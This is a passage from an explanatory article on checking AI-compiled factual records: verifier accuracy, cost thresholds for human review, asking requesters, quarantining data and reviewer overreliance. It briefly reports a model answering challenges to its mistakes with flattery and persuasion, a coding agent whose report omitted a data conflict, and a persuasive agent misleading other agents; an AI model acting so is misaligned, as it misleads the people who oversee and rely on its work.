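The best model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 7.7 percentage points above the human coders on F1, which combines precision and recall. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had recall 9 to 10 points higher than the human coders, who may have skipped minor posts in long careers. Two Qwen models scored about the same as the human coders on F1, though one had lower precision. If the Baidu pages had grown since the human coders worked on them, the newer text would account for part of the gap in recall.

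The searching test covered 398 officials from the United States and other OECD countries. It compared records based on the agent's evidence with records that the same coders made from Wikipedia. The agent's evidence raised recall by 17.4 points and lowered precision by 5.1 points, for an F1 gain of 9.4 points. For an official with 32 known facts, this means roughly 26 correct claims and 3 wrong ones, compared with 20 correct and 1 wrong from Wikipedia. The shorter Wikipedia record might still be better for a database that people rely on for individual facts, because a smaller share of its claims are wrong.

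The reference set also favors the agents. It combines claims from ten biographies per official, six of them written by agents, and keeps only the claims that the agents' collected pages support, so it leaves out true claims from Wikipedia that those pages don't cover. The set may also be unfair to later systems. A version of the pipeline with GPT-5.5 had recall 12.6 points higher than the Grok version and precision 7.9 points lower, but some of its extra "errors" could be true facts missing from the original ten biographies.

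The team also compared the agent with three human researchers on the Luxembourg diplomat. The agent scored 100% on precision and 79% on recall, while the researchers averaged 94% and 72%. The "Loyalist" error didn't lower the agent's precision, apparently because the entry still counted as a partial match.

The pipeline's best example of not confusing two people with the same name is its biography of a Greek diplomat who shares his name with a physicist. The diplomat had no Wikipedia page, and the agent had to sort through 245 search results, but the finished biography had a precision of 100%. The team chose to describe this one case, so it doesn't show how often the pipeline avoids such errors. The result also depended on the researchers knowing enough about the diplomat to supply identifying details in advance.

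ClaimProbe and ClaimWriter extend the separation to longer texts. They extract facts from the sources, map them to an outline and write only from those facts. Hallucination reportedly fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5. How much that means depends on the judge, since one that compares the text only with the extracted facts would miss any mistake made during extraction.

### Who checks the checker?

The most detailed test of verifiers comes from the neighboring field of computer-use agents, which operate websites, for example to find and buy a face wash that a magazine recommends. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared three programs that read a log of the agent's work and decide whether it succeeded.

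Their own program, the Universal Verifier, first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, because a model that writes and applies the criteria in one step tends to tailor them to whatever the agent did. The verifier then picks the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and compares them with the agent's account. In the face-wash task, it detected that the agent had copied the name "Cardon" as "Caron".

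The team tested the verifiers on two sets of human-labelled runs. Rosset had refined the Universal Verifier on the first set, so the second, with 106 runs labelled by outside annotators, is the better test. The first two columns of numbers below come from the second set. The last two show the results of applying the same rates to a hypothetical collection in which 10% of records are wrong.

| Verifier | Failures it passed | Successes it rejected | Wrong records among those accepted | Records rejected |
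|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 7.0% | 15% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 4.8% | 17% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 3.7% | 23% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 3.9% | 34% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 1.3% | 37% |

If a share *e* of the records is wrong, and the verifier passes a share *f* of the wrong ones and rejects a share *m* of the right ones, the share of accepted records that are wrong is

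*ef* ÷ (*ef* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *m*)).

The Universal Verifier would cut errors from 10% to about 1.3%, but it would send back more than a third of the records, most of them correct. These rates come from shopping and booking tasks, so they only illustrate the trade-off for factual records. With the newer GPT-5.2, WebVoyager and WebJudge passed fewer failed tasks but rejected more successful ones.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.58, and pairs of annotators had values between 0.53 and 0.57. But the annotators worked first without the verifier's verdict and then with it. Agreement was only 0.39 before they saw the verdict and 0.63 after. The claim of human-level agreement may therefore depend on how the team combined the labels.

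The annotators changed 16.6% of their judgments after seeing the verdict, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed real failures they had missed, or deferred to a confident explanation. Showing some annotators a deliberately wrong verdict would help distinguish between these possibilities.

Verifiers also do better when they can see how the agent worked. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model looked for methodological problems that researchers had planted. It was right 55% of the time with the paper alone and 82% with the paper, logs and code. This suggests giving a verifier of factual records the agent's trajectory along with the finished entry.

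### When writer and verifier share sources

Two verifiers can agree because a claim is true or because they make the same mistake. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 claims are wrong. In 60 of them, the agent misread a page or made something up. In the other 40, the page itself is false or out of date. A verifier that reads the same pages and catches 90% of the first kind, but none of the second, leaves 46 errors. Adding a second such verifier would only reduce the total to about 41, even if its mistakes were independent of the first's. If an independent search caught half of the 46 instead, 23 would remain.

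Sharing a model can cause a similar problem. In *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) had one copy of Llama 3.1 write answers and two other copies correct them in turn. Each copy had different instructions, and none had sources to consult. The researchers instructed the writer to sound certain and avoid disclaimers. In 93 of the prompts, the user asked about something invented, such as a 2017 "Geneva Protocol" on predictive sentencing.

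Three human annotators judged that 10 of the 93 answers still presented the invented thing as real after both reviews. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately. They labelled only the final answers, so the experiment doesn't show how many false answers the reviewers had fixed.

Gosmar and Dahl also used another copy of Llama 3.1 to score the answers. Judges from two other model families, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, followed the human labels more closely, with correlations of about 0.77 in absolute value, compared with 0.48 for the Llama 3.1 scorer. This fits the idea that a model is a poor judge of its own kind of mistake. But Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 are newer than Llama 3.1 and may simply be better judges.

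Letting the verifiers discuss a claim doesn't make them independent. In an adversarial experiment that Kuznetsov and colleagues cite, a single persuasive agent made a group of agents less accurate and more likely to agree on wrong answers.

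## When a record should be left blank or sent to a person

When a verifier marks a claim as doubtful, the pipeline can accept the value anyway, leave the field blank, search again, ask the person who requested the record, or send the field to a reviewer. The best choice depends on why the claim is doubtful and how much harm a mistake would cause.

| Signal | Example from Marlock's record | Sensible next step |
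|---|---|---|
| No evidence | No page mentions his education | Reword the search once or twice, then leave the field blank |
| Conflicting sources | The staff page and a council notice give different end dates for his term | Look for a newer or more official source, then send the field to a reviewer |
| Ambiguous name | The results cover a harbour official and a hurdler | Ask the requester which man is meant, or stop |
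| Verifiers disagree | One verifier passes his starting date and another can't find it in the cited minutes | Send the field to a reviewer if the risk justifies the cost |

A value with no supporting evidence should usually be left blank rather than sent to a reviewer, who would have to do the research from scratch. A reviewer can compare a value with a passage in about a minute, but the best of Zhu and colleagues' human researchers spent about seven hours on the Luxembourg diplomat.

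### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a value has probability *p* of being wrong, an error costs *L* and a review costs *R*. Accepting the value without review costs *pL* on average. If the reviewer always finds and fixes the error, reviewing costs *R*. A review is therefore worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *R*, or

*p* > *R*/*L*.

If a review costs $4 and an error costs $100, a review is worth its cost when the value is more than 4% likely to be wrong. At a 10% chance of error, accepting the value costs $10 on average, so the review saves $6. At 1%, accepting it costs $1 on average, so the review wastes $3. The threshold varies between fields because some errors cost more than others. It is 80% for a hobby if a wrong one costs $5, and 0.4% for a date of birth if a wrong one costs $1,000.

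The idea of leaving a record blank or sending it to a person goes back to a rule Chow published in 1970 for when a program should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains the rule. The penalties for guessing in benchmark scores are based on the same reasoning.

Human reviewers miss some errors, so Lonkar (2026) adds the error rate that remains after review to the threshold. If 2% of values are still wrong after review, the threshold rises from 4% to 6%. The paper, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, is theoretical and reports no experiments.

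Leaving a field blank also has a cost. If a missing value costs the database's users $3, a blank is cheaper than a $4 review, and the pipeline should leave the field empty whenever the chance of error exceeds 3%. If a missing value costs them $20, the review is a better choice than a blank.

### A worked case

Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 records are wrong. A verifier flags 80 of the wrong records and 135 of the correct ones, so reviewers see 215. The other 785 enter the database, including 20 that are wrong. A weaker verifier also flags 135 correct records but only 30 of the wrong ones. The table assumes that reviewers fix every error they see.

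| | No review | Review everything | Verifier catches 80 | Verifier catches 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records reviewed | 0 | 1,000 | 215 | 165 |
| Records accepted without review | 1,000 | 0 | 785 | 835 |
| Errors among those | 100 (10%) | – | 20 (2.5%) | 70 (8.4%) |
| Cost of reviews | $0 | $4,000 | $860 | $660 |
| Cost of errors | $10,000 | $0 | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| Total | $10,000 | $4,000 | $2,860 | $7,660 |

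About 37% of the records that the better verifier flags are wrong, compared with 2.5% of the rest. These error rates fall on opposite sides of the 4% threshold, so it makes sense to review the flagged records and accept the others.

Relying on the weaker verifier costs nearly twice as much as reviewing everything. It sends fewer records to reviewers, but 8.4% of the records it passes are wrong, so the passed records need review as well. With 135 false alarms, a verifier has to catch at least 69 of the 100 errors to cost less than full review.

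Reviewing every record also becomes cheaper than using even the better verifier once an error costs more than about 39 reviews, or $157. *DATUM* (2026), which describes a system for spatial reasoning, makes this comparison for error costs between 1 and 200 reviews. Its system stayed cheaper than full review up to a higher error cost than the other automated methods did, but full review eventually became cheaper than it too.

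A second verifier can help if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Suppose both catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 15% of correct records, as the better verifier does here. A record that both pass has a 0.6% chance of being wrong. The chance is 12% if they disagree and 76% if both flag it, so disagreement alone justifies a $4 review. If people reviewed every record that either verifier flagged, they would see about 346 records and miss four errors. The reviews and missed errors together would cost roughly $1,780. Verifiers that read the same pages would do worse.

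The estimate doesn't have to be exact. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which studies how to combine two such reports, points out that a poor method of combining them costs money only when it changes the decision. With a 4% threshold, a 12% chance of error leads to the same decision as a 20% chance.

### Estimating the chance of error

Bad probability estimates can still put many records on the wrong side of the threshold. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities contain significant errors. Language models' confidence estimates are often too high, and telling a model the penalty for a mistake can distort them further.

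Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, had four models estimate the chance that proposed code changes would fail their tests. When the prompt set the penalty for accepting bad code at ten times the penalty for rejecting good code, the models' estimates moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, compared with a prompt that set equal penalties. The estimates should have stayed the same, because the penalties don't affect whether the code fails.

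Much of that movement was ordinary variation between runs, since it was only 2 to 7 points larger than the variation between repeats of an identical prompt. For one model, the difference could have been chance. But a difference of a few points matters when the threshold is 4%.

Kudum and colleagues then had a program apply the ten-to-one rule to both sets of estimates. All four models did better with the estimates they had given under equal costs. A pipeline should therefore ask the model only for the chance of error, keep the costs out of the prompt and let a program apply the threshold. The models still weren't useful at high stakes. Even with the better estimates, the program accepted at most 2.25% of the code changes, although half of all the changes were good.

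Records with known answers help set the threshold. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a cheap judge that passes its uncertain cases to GPT-6. Increasing the number of labelled examples from 96 to 384 cut the share of cases passed on from 32% to 13%, and the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy fell from 5.2% to 2.9%.

*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) points out that the overall error rate has to be measured on real work. Tests with planted errors can measure what share of errors a verifier misses, but not how common errors are, because the researchers decide how many to plant.

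Accepted records also need spot checks, since nobody would otherwise see what the verifier misses. Lonkar shows that finding no errors in a sample doesn't prove the error rate is zero. To be 95% confident that fewer than 4% of accepted records are wrong, someone would have to check 74 at random and find no errors. *Beyond Memory* (Saboia Moreira and Sweet, 2026) describes two experiments with an agent-maintained wiki, each reported as producing 20 answers out of 20. A later audit found that only 14 answers in one experiment and 12 in the other were based on evidence.

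When reviewers can't check every record above the threshold, the pipeline has to rank them. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that the best policy is to send the cases with the largest expected savings first, so each additional review saves less than the one before. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on whether a reviewer can fix the problem. A doubtful law degree with no source would then rank below a doubtful date that the reviewer can look up.

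A backlog raises the real cost of a review, because other records wait while the reviewer works. In the *Queue & AI* (2026) model, congestion raises the threshold for review and reduces the effort reviewers spend on each draft. If waiting adds $4 to each $4 review, the threshold in the worked case doubles to 8%.

### An audit that allowed "unknown"

Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, used agents to trace the history of the UCR archive, a standard collection of 128 datasets for testing programs that classify time series. For each dataset, they wanted to know what question the original researchers had asked, where the labels came from and whether the test data overlapped with the training data. In one case, the original researchers had recorded pigs' airway pressure to detect bleeding, but the task in the archive is to identify which of 52 pigs produced each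 recording.

The audit had five stages:

1. A script filled in basic details, such as the number of recordings, and left every question of judgment open.
2. An agent read the original publication and drafted the answers. It had to quote the sentence behind each important claim and give its location. It could not answer from memory.
3. A second agent read every listed source before it saw the draft. It then marked each decisive claim as confirmed, misquoted, not found, contradicted or omitted, and worked out the answers again.
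4. Claude Opus and GPT Astra separately rederived the published verdicts and facts from the completed records. A third agent reconciled their answers.
5. The authors decided every verdict on which the agents disagreed or the third agent had low confidence. They reread the sources for contested datasets.

If the sources didn't answer a question, the agent had to enter "unknown" or "undocumented" and note what was missing. Every answer also carried a tag showing whether it came from a source, the data or inference. Under these rules, the education field in Marlock's record would read "unknown: no retrieved page mentions it".

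Reading the sources before the draft matters because the draft can suggest what to look for, just as including the proposed birthday in a search leads back to the hurdler.

The agents could not rule out overlap between training and test data for 65 of the 128 datasets because the necessary information was missing. Swelam and colleagues counted none of these as passes, but they counted four datasets with an undocumented original task or label source as real-world tasks. Adding up results this way can turn a blank into a favorable answer.

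Errors could survive if all the agents agreed on them. The two fact-checking agents worked from records that earlier agents had written, and kept the existing value when a record was inconclusive. The audit is a useful model for a guarded pipeline, but Swelam and colleagues don't report how many mistakes each stage caught or how many remained among the agreed verdicts, so we can't tell how much the safeguards help.

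### Setting rows aside and stopping

*Schemas That Hold* (Rankothge, Hodgkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that loads folders of scientific tables into a database. Agents propose how to organize the data, a program runs up to 39 kinds of checks on each proposal, and a person approves the design and then the load. The agents never write the values. The program moves any row or value it can't place into quarantine, a separate store that keeps the original content and the reason it couldn't be placed.

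In 25 runs on five biomedical datasets, 10 of the first proposals failed a check. Agents repaired nine, and a reviewer's one-line comment helped fix the tenth. Rankothge and colleagues report that the pipeline caught every failure, but they count only failed checks as failures, which leaves out mistakes that no check covers. In all five runs on one dataset, the reviewer asked for a separate table of people, which the checks didn't require.

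The researchers ran a better test by planting one error in each of nine copies of the data. The pipeline quarantined the bad data in five copies, marked values as missing in one, and logged the problem in the other three. In one copy, a tissue sample had two conflicting cancer subtypes. The pipeline kept the first and quarantined the second. A general-purpose coding agent, given the same files three times, stored both as valid each time, and one of its three reports didn't mention the conflict.

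Keeping the first value is still risky because the choice depends on the file's row order. If two pages gave different end dates for Marlock's term, an equivalent rule would accept whichever date the agent read first, so quarantining both would be safer.

Quarantined rows can also reveal a wider fault. An early version of one dataset contained 32,453 apparent duplicates with different values, which revealed that an identifier column was missing. Similarly, many conflicting birthdays could indicate that an agent was mixing up people with the same name.

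When a person's identity is in doubt, setting aside one value isn't enough, because every field may describe the wrong person. It is safer to stop the whole run, as *mimeo* does when no user can choose between the candidates. The tool prints the exact option the user must fill in to identify the person. But its single search could miss Marlock if all the results were about the hurdler.

*mimeo* removes quotations that don't closely match the stored source text and saves them in an audit file. In eight runs, it removed 41 of 311 quotations. With the check turned off, 2 of the 36 quotations in the output were invented and attributed to living people. With it on, none of the 34 quotations was invented, but one had the wrong source.

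### Asking the requester

Stopping to ask a question is useful only if someone can answer it. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoBench, a test of whether agents ask when a request is unclear. It has 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 deliberately ambiguous points. One question refers to a studio's game that "won an award", but two of the studio's games won awards. If the agent asks a suitable question, a model playing the user names the award.

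The main comparison covers 146 ambiguous points that nine models all reached. The table shows how often a model got past one of these points, averaged over the models.

| What the agent did | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed after at most three searches | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |

Every model succeeded much more often when it asked. The agents chose when to ask, so the cases aren't strictly comparable, but the gap of about 37 points is too large to dismiss. In a separate test, Tao and colleagues removed the ambiguity from the questions, and the accuracy of five models rose by 27 to 40 points.

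The small gap between light and heavy searching is weaker evidence, because agents probably searched more when a point was harder, so the extra searches may not have made their answers worse. But they clearly didn't make up for the missing detail, since searching can't establish which Edvin Marlock a clerk had in mind.

Most models asked too rarely, searching and then asking at between 23% and 55% of the 146 points. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max, which Tao and colleagues left out of this comparison, averaged 0.07 questions per task, although 94.7% of those questions were on target. Reminding ten models that a request might be ambiguous raised their average score for detecting ambiguity from 45.3% to 64.9%, but their accuracy on complete questions rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

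Models were generally better at noticing false details than ambiguous names, probably because a false detail conflicts with the search results. A fixed check for ambiguous names is therefore safer than instructing the model to ask when it is unsure.

The 93.4% is probably higher than a working database would achieve, because the simulated user always had a clue that settled the matter and replied at once. A real clerk might not know the answer or might take a week to reply.

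### How well reviewers catch errors

The worked case assumed that reviewers catch everything. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 162 people recruited online, who checked AI-generated tables about three articles on threatened animals. The fields included the study's location and main finding, and on average 30% of the values were wrong. Some participants could open the whole article, some saw the three most relevant passages, and some saw another model's explanation of the value.

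The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages for accuracy and acceptance.

| What reviewers saw | Time per value | Judgments correct | Wrong values accepted (approx.) | Correct values rejected (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 19% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 60% | 2% |

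The three groups had similar overall accuracy, but the people who read explanations accepted most of the wrong values and were just as confident as the others.

The explanations were unusually one-sided, because Irons and colleagues told participants that another AI would check each value but prompted that AI to justify the value. An explanation that gave the case for and against might do less harm. The differences were also mostly in lists and summaries, and were small for short facts such as a location, which make up most of Marlock's fields.

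At these rates, reviewers given passages in the worked case would miss about 15 of the 80 errors sent to them, leaving 35 in the database and raising the total cost from $2,860 to about $4,400. Reviewers given one-sided explanations would miss about 48, for a total of roughly $7,600. That is about the same as the total for the weaker verifier with perfect reviewers, and it excludes the cost of correct values that reviewers reject.

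Other experiments found that people accept wrong AI output too readily. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), up to 51.3% of participants accepted false but plausible answers without checking the video, and their confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people answering health questions opened few pages and did worse when the AI overview above the search results was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that people generally judged AI-written plans and drafts less accurately when they contained planted errors.

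Citations can help if they link directly to the evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested links from claims about data to the analysis steps behind them. Participants tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate with these links than with program code or no explanation. They also tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with the links than with no explanation. Together with the results for passages, this suggests showing reviewers the evidence itself and leaving out the model's argument for the value.

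A reviewer who sees only the passage would approve the hurdler's birthday, just as an automatic support check does. The reviewer also needs the details that identify the right Marlock and any source that gives a different date.

Reviewers also need a reason to check records. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a March 2026 paper on service workers who failed to check AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. It also describes a Harvard study in which a model responded with flattery and other persuasion when consultants challenged its mistakes. A reviewer who doubts a record should therefore go back to the sources instead of asking the agent that wrote it.

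A pipeline can measure how well its reviewers perform. Lonkar recommends recording whether each review corrected an error, accepted one, changed a correct value or left the matter unresolved. Accepted errors and changes to correct values can be identified only when the right answer is already known, so the pipeline has to mix some records with known answers into the reviewers' queue.
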